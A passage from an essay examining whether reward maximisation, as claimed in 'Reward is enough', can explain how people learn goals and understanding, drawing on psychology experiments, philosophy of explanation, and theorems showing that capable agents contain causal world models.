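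The playing children were not bad at planning, since jumping is efficient if the goal is to get a pencil by jumping. That goal isn't just an observer's invention, because the children's behaviour changed with the instructions. In Gershman's view, children choose such goals because the results are less predictable and teach them something about their own abilities. There are also two possible explanations that don't involve expected prediction errors. The children may also just enjoy jumping, or they may have assumed that an adult who suggests a game beside a large spiral wants somebody to walk along it.

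Adults also pursue goals that serve no obvious need. Gershman mentions Bruce Masters, who held the record for the most pubs visited, with 46,495. Expected surprise might explain his first few hundred visits, but he presumably knew what to expect from the later ones. The record itself was probably a large part of the attraction, and a record is worth having largely because other people recognise it.

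### Goals from other people

In 1961 the psychologist Albert Bandura and his colleagues showed that children who had watched an adult attack a doll were more likely to attack it themselves later, even though nobody had rewarded the adult. Rigoli suggests that the children had worked out that the adult wanted to damage the doll, and had come to want this too. He calls this imitative incentive learning. Unlike the cue that the rats came to value, the new goal doesn't have to occur together with anything already rewarding.

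The evidence for Rigoli's proposal is thin. The children in Bandura's research may have copied the movements automatically, or wanted to be like the adult. In a 2004 experiment by Henk Aarts and colleagues, people who read about someone trying to earn money then pursued money more themselves, but only if they already cared about it. Rigoli points out that this is evidence against his proposal, because reading about the goal seems to have activated it in people who already had it rather than created it in those who didn't. In a better test, someone would watch another person work to turn on a meaningless light. The experimenter would then see whether the observer, when alone, used a different method to turn it on.

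Children may adopt other people's goals because approval is itself an innate reward, as the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in 2025. On his account, people get a reward signal when they think someone they admire approves of them, and imagining the approval can be enough. A girl whose older sister admires lawyers could then feel proud of studying law while alone in her room. This explains how one innate reward could lead to very different ambitions in different families. But some people keep an ambition after they stop caring what their family thinks. To explain that, Byrnes needs something like Sripada's attachment, which would make the law rewarding in its own right.

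In 1971 the psychologist Edward Deci found signs that paying people for an activity can make them like it less, the opposite of what should happen if learning spreads reward from one thing to another. He had 24 students work on a block puzzle in three sessions, and in the second he paid half of them a dollar for each shape they completed. During each session he left the room for eight minutes and timed how long they kept working on the puzzle when they could have read magazines instead. In the third session, when he paid nobody, the students he had paid spent less of this time on the puzzle than they had in the first session, while the others spent slightly more. Deci thought the paid students had come to see money as their reason for solving puzzles, but they may just have been disappointed that the money had stopped. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant by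 the usual standard.

Researchers who have combined the later experiments disagree about how common the effect is. Judy Cameron and David Pierce concluded in 1994 that rewards do not generally reduce interest. In 1999 Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan analysed 128 experiments and found that when people expected a prize or payment, they later spent less of their free time on an interesting task, whereas praise tended to increase that time. They objected that Cameron and Pierce had mixed interesting tasks with dull ones, in which people have little interest to lose. In 2001 Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko separated the two kinds of task and also found that rewards reduced interest in the interesting ones, though mainly when the reward depended little on how well people did. So payment probably can weaken interest in something that people already enjoy, but not every reward does. An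 account in which value simply spreads from money to whatever earns it can't explain this unless it also includes what people take the payment to mean.

### One currency or several

These sources of reward could all contribute to a single number, as Silver and colleagues assume. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), the computer scientist Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied that an agent with several needs should keep its rewards separate. Suppose one job scores 10 for pay and 0 for free time, a second scores 0 for pay and 10 for free time, and a third scores 4 for both. Many people would take the third job, but it would never rank first on a weighted average of the two scores. Whatever the weights, the third job averages 4 and one of the others averages at least 5.

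A single number can still describe the worker's choice if, for instance, the worker rates each job by the lower of its two scores, which gives 0, 0 and 4. The example therefore rules out a weighted sum but not a single scale. Vamplew and colleagues make a better argument, based on changing needs. If a worker has stored only one total for each job, and a new baby makes free time more important, the worker has to learn the totals again. A worker who has kept separate records of pay and free time can recombine them the same day.

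Researchers also disagree about whether the brain contains a common scale at all. The neuroscientists Hayden and Niv suggest that it doesn't represent economic value in this sense. Many neurons respond more strongly to options that a person or animal values more, but they may be doing something other than measuring value. Sripada defends the common scale in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (2026). He argues that without one, people would need a separate exchange rate for every pair of goods, which would be too complicated to manage. He also cites brain scans in which the same few regions respond to food, money, attractive faces and moral outcomes, and activity in those regions predicts what people choose.

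Hayden and Niv's counterexample is a learner that adjusts its policy directly. In rock, paper, scissors, it might learn to play each move a third of the time, but these probabilities do not measure how good each move is. Sripada answers that the policy does convey information about value, since following it maximises expected value. But that only describes what the policy optimises, and it could also be true of a learner that represented no values. His stronger reply is that, during learning, the total reward from each round determines how far the probabilities move, and that total can combine food, safety and anything else. So the agent uses a common scale when it learns, even if it doesn't use one when it acts.

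Sripada gives a similar reply to cases where two systems in the brain disagree. Planning might value option A at 12 and option B at 4, while a habit just favours B. These outputs are not comparable, but the brain can still compare how accurate each system has been and how much effort it takes, and follow the better one. People plan more when accuracy earns a larger reward, but only if planning would improve accuracy, which is some evidence that they choose between systems this way. But each such reply makes the common currency view harder to refute, because the scale may now operate during choice, during earlier learning, or in choosing between systems. He accepts that the view would be false in any area where people used simple rules or bare rankings throughout.

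*Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* argues that people have no universal scale for comparing options and can compare them only with respect to some more specific value, which their goals or current state supply. On this view, a novel and a bottle of wine have no general ranking, but one may be the better present for a particular aunt. If that is right, there may be no way to compare options without a goal, so goals do more than add to the value of options.

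People also have to divide the world into options before they can value any of them, and part of what they value may lie in how they do this. Suppose a man left the army ten years ago and no longer cares about discipline. He still divides his day into time on duty and time off, and when he has a free afternoon he asks himself whether he has earned it. If he asked whether to stay in or go out, he might spend it differently. His present rewards don't explain why he asks the first question instead of the second.

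Some of these divisions come from a person's culture. In 2018 Johannes Gerwien and Christiane von Stutterheim had French and German speakers watch videos and press a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely to press it when someone changed direction, which French tends to mark with a new verb. This shows that people can divide up the same events differently, though not that they value them differently. As long as the former soldier keeps asking his question, a complete list of what he finds rewarding will not be enough to predict how he spends his afternoons, even if the question is just a leftover habit and his real values are the ones he would give if asked.

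### By what standard?

If people learn their goals, there must be some standard that makes one goal better to learn than another. Sripada considers a learner with a higher-order reward function, which scores possible reward functions and selects the best. But the origin of the higher-order function also needs explaining. Gershman's learner, for example, chooses its own goals but did not choose its preference for goals likely to lead to surprises.

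Sripada argues that a learner's initial reward function continues to matter even after a lot of experience, whereas initial beliefs often stop mattering. Two people who disagree about whether a coin is fair will come to agree if they watch it land often enough, provided neither was completely certain at the start. They converge because accuracy is the standard for both, and the tosses show who is more accurate. But a learner's reward function is itself the standard. If one animal is rewarded for cheese and another for grapes, they can explore the same kitchen for years and will only get better at finding different foods.

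The regress can stop at a standard that nobody learned. Natural selection could have given people a liking for sugar or approval because ancestors who had it left more descendants. That would explain where the standard came from, but it wouldn't make it a good one. People who know this can still wish they liked sugar less.

People may also acquire some goals without applying any standard. Juechems and Summerfield think that how people set their own goals is probably partly arbitrary. If a boy wants to be a lawyer only because he picked up the ambition from his sister, reward may explain how hard he studies, but he didn't adopt the ambition because it scored well by some standard.

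The problem is hardest when a choice will change a person's reward function. Gershman gives the example of deciding to have a baby, which can radically alter what a person finds rewarding. A couple who love travel, quiet and long nights of sleep may rate life with a baby poorly now, but a year after the birth rate it above everything they used to enjoy. They can't decide by comparing rewards, because the result depends on whether they use their current reward function or the one they would have after the birth, and neither includes a rule for choosing between the two.

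## What understanding is and how people acquire it

People need to know how things work to reach their goals, and some spend years finding this out even when no other goal seems to depend on it. If reward maximisation explains human understanding, it should explain why people make this effort and how they correctly work out the causes of what they observe.

### Knowing a formula and understanding a pendulum

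Suppose two students have memorised the formula for the time a pendulum takes to swing out and back:

T = 2π√(L/g)

Here L is the pendulum's length and g is the strength of gravity. For a length of 1 metre, both students calculate about 2 seconds. The first student can do little else with the formula. The second can work out that the same pendulum would take about 5 seconds on the Moon, and that a pendulum clock loses time in summer because its metal rod expands. She also knows that a heavier weight would make no difference. She has some understanding of the pendulum because she grasps what its timing depends on. Understanding comes in degrees, since the first student could get the Moon question right if a teacher gave him the Moon's gravity, but he wouldn't recognise the slow clock as a question about L.

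According to the philosopher James Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, an explanation describes how changing one thing would change another. The change to the first thing has to be an intervention, which means that it comes from outside and can affect the second thing only through the first.

Woodward uses a barometer to show that something can predict an event without explaining it. A fall in air pressure lowers the barometer's reading and also brings a storm, so anyone who watches the dial can predict storms. But if someone moved the dial at random and nailed it in place, the reading would no longer have anything to do with the weather.

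The pendulum formula can mislead in the same way. Rearranging it gives the length from the time of one full swing, L = gT²/4π², which is correct for any pendulum that swings freely. But if someone grabs the weight and moves it back and forth faster, the pendulum does not get shorter. The length explains the time but not the reverse, although one can calculate either from the other.

For Woodward, a relationship can explain something if it would continue to hold under some range of interventions, even if it has exceptions outside that range. The pendulum formula works for small swings, but a pendulum released from the horizontal has a period about 18 per cent longer than the formula gives. A student who knows this limit understands more than one who applies the formula to every swing.

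In "Understanding Why" (2016), the philosopher Alison Hills lists what people can do if they understand why something is so. They can follow someone else's explanation and give one in their own words. They can also work out the result from the cause and the cause from the result, both in the original case and in similar ones. The second student could presumably do all this for the slow clock, and could say what would happen to it in a cold winter.

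Hills's list separates understanding from knowing a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports her example of someone who hears that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, and so believes it. This person may have only a vague sense of how the two ideas are connected. Similarly, a child who learns from a reliable adult that the Moon's gravity causes the tides knows why there are tides, but will probably keep asking questions because they don't yet see how the Moon could do this.

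Some philosophers doubt that understanding needs any special ability. Emily Sullivan points out that ordinary knowledge requires abilities too. To know that a traffic light is red, a driver must be able to notice if it is green instead. Kareem Khalifa calls the abilities involved in understanding "especially unspecial", since scientists use them whenever they test one explanation against another. These are reasonable objections to treating understanding as a mysterious extra state of mind. However, a driver who can tell red from green may have no idea why the light changes, and Hills's list concerns "why" questions like this one.

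People can also perform a task well without understanding how they do it. To turn left, a cyclist first steers slightly to the right so that the bicycle leans left. Most cyclists do this but would deny it if asked.

"Reward is enough" defines knowledge much more loosely, as information internal to the agent. This includes information the agent was born with, and Silver and colleagues write of a newborn gazelle's "innate understanding of predator evasion". The gazelle runs from the lion, which is what matters for its survival. But it might run just as fast from a lion behind glass, and the definition doesn't require it to know the difference. An account of how reward produces this kind of knowledge could therefore be correct without explaining what the second student has.

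### Learning a maze for nothing

Animals can learn the layout of their surroundings without getting food for it. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put hungry rats in a maze with 14 junctions, once a day. One group always found food at the end and another never did. A third group found no food for ten days, and then found some on day 11. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* reports that on day 12 the third group did as well as the rats that had found food every day. They had apparently learned the layout earlier and had no reason to use it until there was food, a pattern psychologists call latent learning.

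The simple learning rule can't easily account for such a sudden change. If the maze has had no value until now, one meal raises the value of only the last position. Each further run extends that value back by one position, so it would take about 14 runs for the meal to affect the choice at the first junction. Some versions of the rule credit the whole route at once, but they would also credit any wrong turns the rat had made that day.

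The rats still had some rewards during the first ten days. Those without food also made somewhat fewer errors over time, perhaps because they disliked the maze and wanted the experimenter to take them out. They may also have enjoyed exploring. So the experiment shows that rats can learn a layout without food, but not that they can learn it without any reward.

In 1948 Tolman described what rats learn as a "cognitive map". Later psychologists took this as an early claim about representations inside the animal, although Delmore (2025) argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that they badly distorted his meaning by reading later psychology into it. Either way, the rats could use what they had learned for a purpose they acquired later. That is part of understanding, though the rats may have known where each turn led without knowing why.

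Jan Gläscher and colleagues ran a human version in 2010, with 18 people in a brain scanner. On each trial, a person pressed one of two keys, which led to a new picture, and then pressed again to reach a final picture. Each key led to one picture 70 per cent of the time and to another 30 per cent. In the first session, the participants could not win money and the experimenters told them which key to press each time. The participants then learned how much money each final picture was worth and could choose freely.

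On the first free choice, 13 of the 18 picked the better key. They had never received money for either key, so they must have combined what they knew about the pictures with the new information about money. The result is modest, since 18 people guessing at random would do at least this well about one time in twenty.

The brain scans were more informative. Gläscher and colleagues modelled learning in the first session with an error that contains no reward:

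error = 1 − predicted probability of the picture that appeared

If someone thinks a picture has a 0.5 probability of appearing and it appears, the error is 0.5, and with a step size of 0.2 their estimate rises to 0.6. Activity in parts of the parietal and prefrontal cortex followed this error, while activity in the striatum followed the reward prediction error once there was money to win. People therefore seem to have a way of improving a world model that doesn't depend on how much they gain. But the participants had agreed to take part for payment and may have guessed that the pictures would matter later, so reward may have been why they attended to the pictures, even if it did not determine what they learned.

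### A box with two levers

Children look for information as well as absorbing it. Laura Schulz and Elizabeth Bonawitz (2007) showed preschoolers, averaging four years and nine months old, a box with two levers. For some children, the experimenter and the child pressed both levers together and two toys popped up, so nobody could tell which lever worked which toy. Other children saw the levers work separately. The experimenter then brought out a new box and left the children to play with both boxes for a minute.

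Children who had seen the levers work separately mostly preferred the new box. Those who had seen both levers pressed together spent more time with the old one, and while playing they pressed its levers one at a time. Both groups were equally familiar with the old box, so a liking for new things doesn't explain the difference. The children in the second group seem to have noticed that they couldn't yet tell what each lever did.

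The children didn't have to plan an experiment to find out, because a child who plays with two levers will sooner or later press only one. Pressing one lever by itself is an intervention of the kind Woodward describes. But it was their preference for the ambiguous box that led them to play with the one where such an accident would be useful.

### Skinner, Chomsky and "Her curl my hair"

Language is a good test of whether reward can explain how people learn complicated structure, because nearly every child learns it and there are records of what parents say in response. In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), Skinner tried to explain speech by the same principles as a rat's lever-pressing. On this account, a thirsty child who says "milk" gets milk, and a child who says "doggy" when there is a dog gets a smile and a "yes!", so each becomes more likely to say the word again in the same situation.

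The linguist Noam Chomsky reviewed Skinner's *Verbal Behavior* in 1959. He complained that Skinner could explain any remark after the fact and had stretched the idea of reinforcement too far. In Skinner's account, people could reinforce themselves by talking to themselves, and a writer could find reinforcement in readers who weren't yet born. Chomsky thought that, used this way, the word lost whatever meaning it had in the laboratory. He also pointed out that children understand and produce sentences they have never met before, and that an immigrant's child can quickly pick up a second language from other children in the street without anyone arranging rewards. He cited latent learning as evidence that even rats can learn without rewards.

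Skinner's defenders, such as Kenneth MacCorquodale, answered in 1970 that Chomsky had not produced evidence that the theory was false. Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon published such evidence the same year. In recordings of three young children, Adam, Eve and Sarah, talking with their parents, they compared the sentences that parents approved with those they disapproved. Whether a sentence was grammatical made little difference. Eve's mother approved of "Her curl my hair" because she was curling Eve's hair. When Sarah said "There's the animal farmhouse", which is grammatical, her mother corrected her because the building was a lighthouse. Brown and Hanlon also found that parents understood badly formed questions about as often as well-formed ones, so the children weren't learning grammar to get answers either.

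As Brown and Hanlon remarked, parents who reward truth and ignore grammar somehow raise adults who speak grammatically and don't always tell the truth.

Later researchers found that parents do react to grammar in subtler ways. In 1984 Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues reported that mothers of two-year-olds repeated about 21 per cent of their children's badly formed sentences, often correcting the mistake, and about 12 per cent of the well-formed ones. This weakens the claim that children get no help, but the help is not reward in the technical sense. When a mother answers "her curl my hair" with "yes, she's curling your hair", she supplies the correct form, whereas a reward signal would show only how good the child's version was.

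Silver and colleagues think that reward can explain language "in its full richness". An agent that understands a warning avoids harm, one that can say "fetch" to a dog gets what it wants, and one that can negotiate may eat better. These benefits are good reasons for having a language, and they would also explain why a miner and a farmer learn different words. They don't explain why an English-speaking child ends up saying "went", because "We goed to the shop" gets the message across and parents are often charmed by it.

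Few children have heard an adult say "goed", so those who say it are unlikely to be repeating a word that somebody rewarded. They have apparently picked up a rule for the past tense and applied it too widely. In 1958 Jean Berko tested whether children can apply such rules to new words. She showed them a drawing of an invented creature called a wug, then a drawing of two, and about three-quarters of the four- and five-year-olds said "wugs". They couldn't have explained the rule, so they did not understand it in Hills's full sense, but they could apply it correctly to a new word.

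Children start to find such patterns before they can talk. In 1996 Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport played eight-month-old babies two minutes of unbroken speech made up of four invented words. Each syllable within a word always led to the same next syllable, while the last syllable of a word could be followed by any of three. The babies later listened longer to syllables in unfamiliar combinations than to the words, so they had noticed, without any reward, which syllables went together.

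### Learning as its own reward

A defender of reward can answer that the babies, the preschoolers and perhaps even Tolman's rats did get a reward, because learning is itself rewarding. *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior* (Murayama and Jach, 2025) develops this idea in criticising how psychologists usually explain motivation. Psychologists often say that people explore and practise because they have a "need for competence". Murayama and Jach call this a black box because it predicts that people will explore but leaves out what the need is and how it produces the exploring.

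They describe a process that could replace it. A learner notices a gap in its knowledge, estimates how rewarding it would be to fill, and looks for the information if the estimate is high enough. Finding the information is rewarding, so the learner values similar information more in future. The new knowledge also reveals new gaps. For example, a girl who has learned that the Moon causes the tides may then wonder why there are usually two high tides a day when the Moon passes overhead only once.

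A learner that works like this would seek knowledge for years and seem to have a need for competence, although no part of it represents competence. Murayama and Jach think that such needs are labels people give to regularities in their own behaviour. Some motivation researchers reply that the labels describe real tendencies, and that a teacher who wants to encourage a class would find the idea of competence more useful than a diagram of computations. Murayama and Jach partly agree, since they don't want to abolish the labels. They also admit that they implicitly assume a motivation to seek rewarding information in the process they propose.

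The theory needs some independent sign that information is rewarding. Otherwise, one could explain any case of unrewarded learning by saying that the learning was the reward. A 2009 experiment by Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka provides some evidence of this kind. They let monkeys choose between a symbol that showed how much water they were about to get and one that gave no information. The choice didn't affect the amount of water, but the monkeys came to prefer the informative symbol. Dopamine neurons that responded to the prospect of water also responded to the prospect of information about it.

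That experiment was about information on a drink, so it doesn't show that monkeys would find learning about tides rewarding. Murayama and Jach leave open what makes information rewarding in general. The reward could depend on how new the information is, how uncertain the learner was beforehand, or how much the learner's beliefs change. These possibilities can lead to very different behaviour, and some are better suited to producing understanding than others.

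### Rewarding control

The psychologist Alison Gopnik suggests that the link between reward and causal understanding may be a reward called empowerment, which computer scientists devised for machines. In an abstract for the IMOL workshop, a meeting about learning driven by intrinsic reward, she explains that an empowered agent is one whose actions make a predictable difference. The measure is

uncertainty about the outcome − uncertainty that remains once the action is known

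Suppose a child flips a switch up and down equally often. If a lamp always follows the switch, knowing the switch's position removes all uncertainty about the lamp. That is 1 bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the lamp follows the switch only 90 per cent of the time, the figure falls to about 0.53 bits. If the lamp flickers at random, the figure is 0, and a child who wanted empowerment would lose interest in the switch.

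This is close to Woodward's idea of a cause. Moving the barometer's dial wouldn't affect the storms, so the dial would give a child no empowerment over the weather, however well it predicted rain. An agent that wanted only good predictions might be satisfied with the barometer. Gopnik thinks that empowerment may explain some distinctive features of how children learn about causes. Her proposal fits the children who went back to the box with two levers, because they could already make both toys pop up but couldn't choose which one.

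Control and understanding still don't always go together. Someone who knows what every button on a remote control does has a lot of control over the television but may have no idea how it works. Empowerment also gives a learner little direct reason to wonder how the Moon raises the tides, because nobody can move the Moon. A fisherman who knows the times of high water can decide when to sail, but he can look those times up in a table without understanding what causes the tides.

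### Drawn to noise

Some ways of rewarding curiosity lead learners to waste time. For example, a machine rewarded for seeing unexpected things may stop in front of a television showing random static, because it can never predict the next frame. Engineers who build such machines call this the noisy TV problem.

In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether people have the same weakness. They analysed data from 57 people who moved through a network of 58 pictures by clicking one of three discs below each. Six pictures lay on a path towards a prize, and two were traps that led back to the start. The other 50 formed a random area, where two of the discs always led to another of the 50 pictures, chosen at random. The participants knew that there were three prizes, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and that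 they had to reach a prize five times. Everyone found the same prize every time, because the chance of reaching either of the others was around one in a hundred million. That prize was worth 2 francs for some people and 3 or 4 for others.

People who had found the 2-franc prize kept returning to the random area, and their searches were as long in the last round as in the second. People who had less to gain elsewhere explored less. But some who already had the 4-franc prize still spent time among the random pictures, even though there was no better prize to find.

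Modirshanechi and colleagues compared computer models that seek different intrinsic rewards. Suppose someone has made 100 moves in the random area and has passed each picture on the path 20 times. A typical random picture has come up only twice, so it is still novel, meaning that the person has seen it rarely compared with the others. It is also still surprising, because each picture always has a chance of about 1 in 50. But little information is left to gain, because the person has had plenty of opportunity to learn that the next picture is random. A learner seeking information gain would therefore lose interest, while one seeking novelty or surprise would not. The novelty-seeking model fitted people's choices best, overall and within each of the three groups.

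The behaviour of the people with the 2-franc prize is not very good evidence that people are attracted to noise, because they knew that two better prizes existed somewhere, and 50 pictures in no particular order must have seemed a likely place to look. The people with the 4-franc prize provide better evidence, but there were only 17 of them, and not all kept exploring. The model has about 30 adjustable numbers, and Modirshanechi and colleagues regard it as a summary of thousands of clicks that may not reflect how people think. It predicted just over 60 per cent of individual choices in the last round, whereas guessing would have predicted a third.

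People still learned while wandering. Afterwards, the participants got a sheet with some of the pictures and drew lines to show which led to which. Thirty of the 57 drew the whole path correctly. The sheet included one picture from the random area, and 28 per cent of participants connected it to the picture that leads into that area. Half of those people had never made that move, so they must have worked out that the entrance could lead to any of the random pictures, including this one. Seeking novelty had given them the evidence, but they still had to infer the connection they hadn't seen.

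### Seeking progress

A learner could avoid the noisy television by seeking learning progress, the rate at which its performance improves. Like Gershman's learner with the crosswords, it would prefer tasks that are difficult but learnable. It would lose interest in random tasks because nobody can get better at them.

Alexandr Ten and colleagues (2021) studied how 382 people chose among four guessing games about what food imaginary monsters liked. Three games had rules, each harder than the last, and the fourth had random answers. After a short compulsory period on each game, people made 250 guesses in whichever games they wanted. The models that best predicted their choices included both how well people were doing and how fast they were improving.

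However, the half of participants who had been told to learn as much as they could for a test at the end tended to choose harder games, including the random one. This is understandable, because a game with a difficult rule and a game with no rule look the same until one finds the rule. Someone's score in the random game could also rise from 4 out of 10 to 6 out of 10 through luck alone, and it would take many more guesses to be sure that they had learned nothing.

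These results seem to conflict with those of Modirshanechi and colleagues, who treat learning progress as a form of information gain and found that novelty explained people's choices better. The difference may come from the tasks, since Ten's participants were choosing what to learn, whereas Modirshanechi's were looking for money that could have been behind any picture. The preschoolers, who also had nothing to win, preferred an ambiguous old toy to a new one. People may seek novelty when searching for something and progress when trying to learn, but nobody has tested this by giving the same people both aims in the same task.

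### From evidence to insight

Whichever intrinsic reward drives curiosity, it can only explain what people choose to look at and for how long. They still have to work out what they are looking at, and sometimes they can do this without new evidence. In Edge's *Learning By Thinking*, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo discusses cases where people gain an insight by rearranging ideas they already have. For instance, someone may see the answer to a problem while explaining it to a friend.

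In 2010, Joseph Williams and Lombrozo studied how explaining affects learning by showing people eight robots of two kinds. People could sort six of the eight correctly by body shape, which was easy to see, and all eight by foot shape, which was harder to notice. Some had to explain why each robot belonged to its kind, while others had to describe it. Both groups saw the robots for the same amount of time, but those who explained were more likely to discover the rule about feet. Lombrozo thinks that trying to explain things leads people to look for patterns that cover every case, and that these patterns help them predict and control things later. But in later experiments, when the only patterns available had exceptions, people who tried to explain made more mistakes because they applied the patterns too widely.

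Reward may have some influence on thinking itself. A student who has often solved problems by drawing a diagram will probably draw one the next time, and a reward learner could pick up that habit like any other. But the student could draw a sound conclusion or a mistaken one from the same diagram, and she has to see which one follows. A reward for the right answer would come too late to help her see this the first time.

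The reward that people feel when they find an answer isn't a reliable guide either. The philosopher Henk de Regt argues that people can have the feeling of understanding without actually understanding, and the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of conspiracy theorists, who get a rich sense of understanding from very poor explanations. Ordinary people also overestimate their understanding. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood things such as zips and flushing toilets, and then to write down how they worked. Most people rated their understanding lower after trying. If this pleasant feeling is the reward for inquiry, it will often reward people for stopping too early.

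Galileo was as curious about the tides as anyone, and in 1632 he published an explanation that delighted him. He thought the Earth's daily rotation and its motion around the Sun together made the seas slosh back and forth, and he dismissed the idea that the Moon was responsible. His theory implied one high tide a day. Sailors knew there were usually two, and Galileo attributed the second to the shape and depth of the sea.

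## Whether maximising reward requires understanding

Galileo did not earn his living from the tides, so he could be wrong about them at little cost. The pebble collector in "Reward is enough" would pay for the same mistake. Its only reward is for collecting pebbles, and if many of them lie low on the beach, it needs to know when the water will be out. Silver and colleagues expect a good collector to have such knowledge, and their argument has roughly these steps:

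1. A rich environment presents an agent with many different problems.
2. To get a high reward there, the agent has to solve them.
3. To solve them, it needs knowledge.
4. Therefore, an agent that gets a high reward in a rich environment has that knowledge.

Silver and colleagues point out that an early human might have been born in the Arctic or in Africa, faced polar bears or lions, and built with ice or with mud. The detailed knowledge needed for every possible life would not fit in one brain, so people cannot be born with it and have to learn. This is a good argument for learning, but it does not establish how much people have to understand.

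The claim that high reward requires solving the problems is about success. The collector has to be on the beach at low water, but it doesn't matter how it manages this. It can also avoid some problems, for instance by moving to a lake, where tides are negligible.

Whether the collector needs knowledge depends on what counts as knowledge. Silver and colleagues count any information inside the agent, and by that definition the collector almost certainly needs it. But a collector that has only memorised a tide table also has knowledge in this sense, and it may have no idea why the water moves. The table will work until engineers build a barrier across the bay that changes the time of low water. A collector that understood how water gets into the bay could expect this change and adjust.

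The conclusion also applies only to agents that already get a high reward. Silver and colleagues conjecture that powerful learners would come to do so, but they do not guarantee how much experience this would take, and they accept that one can construct environments in which learning fails. Suppose the pebbles are in a safe with a six-digit code and every wrong code earns 0. Trying codes in turn would take about half a million attempts on average, while a collector that could read the code on a note beside the safe would need only one.

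Silver and colleagues answer that an agent can learn from what it observes as well as from reward, for example by predicting its next observation. This would help a great deal, but the agent would then be learning partly from prediction errors that don't involve reward, as Gläscher's participants did when they learned which picture followed which. Reward might still explain why the agent made the predictions.

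### Two rules for the same mushrooms

Suppose half the mushrooms in a forest are white and plain, and eating one gives a forager a reward of +2. The other half are red and spotted, and eating one gives her −10. If she avoids red mushrooms, she eats only the white ones and averages (0.5 × 2) + (0.5 × 0), or +1, for each mushroom she finds. If she avoids spotted mushrooms, she eats the same ones and also averages +1. However long she forages, her rewards will never favour one rule over the other.

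Now suppose the poison is in the red skin, and half of the red mushrooms lose their spots. A forager who avoids red still averages +1. But a forager who avoids spots will now eat the spotless red mushrooms, a quarter of all the mushrooms, and she averages (0.5 × 2) + (0.25 × −10), or −1.5.

| Rule | Original forest | Half the red ones lose their spots | Half the white ones gain harmless spots |
|---|---|---|---|
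| Avoid red | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Avoid spots | +1 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| Avoid anything red or spotted | +1 | +1 | +0.5 |

The most cautious forager, who avoids anything red or spotted, copes with the loss of spots without knowing where the poison is. She does less well if white mushrooms gain spots, because she leaves good food behind. Avoiding only red mushrooms works in both cases, but that rule is also a shortcut. It too would average −1.5 if a blight turned half of the red mushrooms white and left the poison in their skins. A forager can prepare for one particular change with a slightly better rule, but to prepare for all of them she has to know what makes a mushroom poisonous.

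### When the environment changes

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a general version of this. It considers an agent whose decisions don't affect its environment, such as a doctor who judges which patients are most at risk. The doctor might move to a ward where all the patients have had a new treatment. She knows about the treatment but can't practise on the ward first. To judge well there, she needs to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause the symptoms.

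The theorem assumes that the agent chooses optimally after every change of a certain kind to any part of the environment, and that it knows what has changed. These changes include setting a variable to a fixed value, which is an intervention in Woodward's sense, and random mixtures of such changes. Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all environments, an observer who knew the agent's payoffs and its choices after each change could reconstruct a causal model of everything that affects the payoff, including which things cause which and how strongly.

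The key step is to find the mixture of changes at which the agent's best choice switches. Suppose wet soil makes mushrooms poisonous with a probability q that the observer doesn't know. The forager must decide whether to eat a mushroom before she sees it. A safe one is worth +2 and a poisonous one −10, so she should eat if the chance of poison is below 1/6. The observer tells her that someone has either soaked the soil, with probability m, or removed all the poison. The chance of poison is then m × q.

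The observer raises m until the forager refuses to eat. If this happens at m = 1/3, then q/3 = 1/6, so q is 0.5. The observer then repeats this with dried soil. If the forager now refuses only when m reaches 5/6, the chance of poison in dry soil is 0.2. The observer has worked out how soil affects poison solely from the forager's choices to accept or refuse mushrooms.

If the agent's choices are only nearly optimal, the reconstructed model is close but not exact, and may omit weak causes. The method also fails in some rare environments, such as those where a variable affects how widely payoffs vary but not their average, so changing it never alters the best choice.

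Richens and Everitt conclude that robust control requires "understanding", by which they mean a causal model. This is close to the ordinary meaning, since people show understanding by answering questions about what would happen if things were different. But the theorem makes the very strong assumption that the agent acts correctly after every change, and such an agent has already answered a huge number of these questions. The theorem is informative in showing that choices about a single payoff also reveal the causal relations between things the agent never sees, which is less obvious.

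The theorem also assumes that the agent is already competent. Richens and Everitt say that training for reward in many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, but that a simple reward signal may not be enough. An agent can't learn the model if its experience doesn't contain the evidence. In the original forest, where every red mushroom has spots and no white one does, a forager who only gathers and eats can't find out whether the colour or the spots matter, however much she wants to.

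### When the goals change

The 2024 theorem doesn't cover a pebble collector, because the collector's actions affect its environment, though Richens and Everitt expect that they could extend the theorem. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider agents whose goals vary while the rules of their world stay the same. They assume that the world has a finite number of situations, that the agent can see which one it is in, and that it can get from any situation to any other. The agent also has to be reasonably good at goals with several steps, such as going to the kitchen, cleaning it, and then returning to the charger. They prove that an observer can recover an approximate world model from such an agent's choices. The model gives the approximate probability that each action leads to each result.

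They do this by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot has to cast a net for pebbles ten times, and each cast succeeds with a probability that the observer doesn't know. If the robot turns left before it starts, its goal is to succeed at most r times, and if it turns right, its goal is to succeed more than r times. A capable robot will turn in the direction that gives it the goal it is more likely to achieve.

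If each cast succeeds with probability 0.7, the chance of more than 6 successes in ten casts is about 0.65, so at r = 6 the robot turns right. The chance of at most 7 is about 0.62, so at r = 7 it turns left. An observer who sees it switch at 7 can infer that the probability of success is between about 0.64 and 0.74. With 100 casts instead of ten, the observer could narrow this range to a width of about 0.01.

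Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem includes a failure rate, δ (delta). The agent must achieve each goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. If it can do this for goals of up to n steps, the error in the recovered probability P is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

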